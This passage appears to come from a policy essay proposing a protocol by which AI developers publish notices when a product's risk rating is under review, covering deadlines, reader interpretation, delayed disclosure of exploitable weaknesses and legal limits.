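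The notice is designed not to delay a product immediately, so that people are more likely to report doubts. A developer might abuse this by leaving ratings under review for as long as possible, so the protocol should treat a missed 30-day deadline like an expired rating. Readers may also assume that every notice means the risk will rise, just as people in the forecasting experiments expected trends to continue. Publishing how often past reviews raised, lowered or kept a rating would give readers a better basis for judging what a notice means.

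If an explanation would reveal a weakness that attackers could use, the developer could publish the date and direction of the change at once, give the details to an outside evaluator, and release them after fixing the problem. The protocol would not replace the legal duties to update or correct a statement, and a company's lawyers might object to a permanent public list of its corrections. It also depends on the developer discovering the trigger and admitting it. In the example, the filter had been off for about three months before the five-day deadline began.
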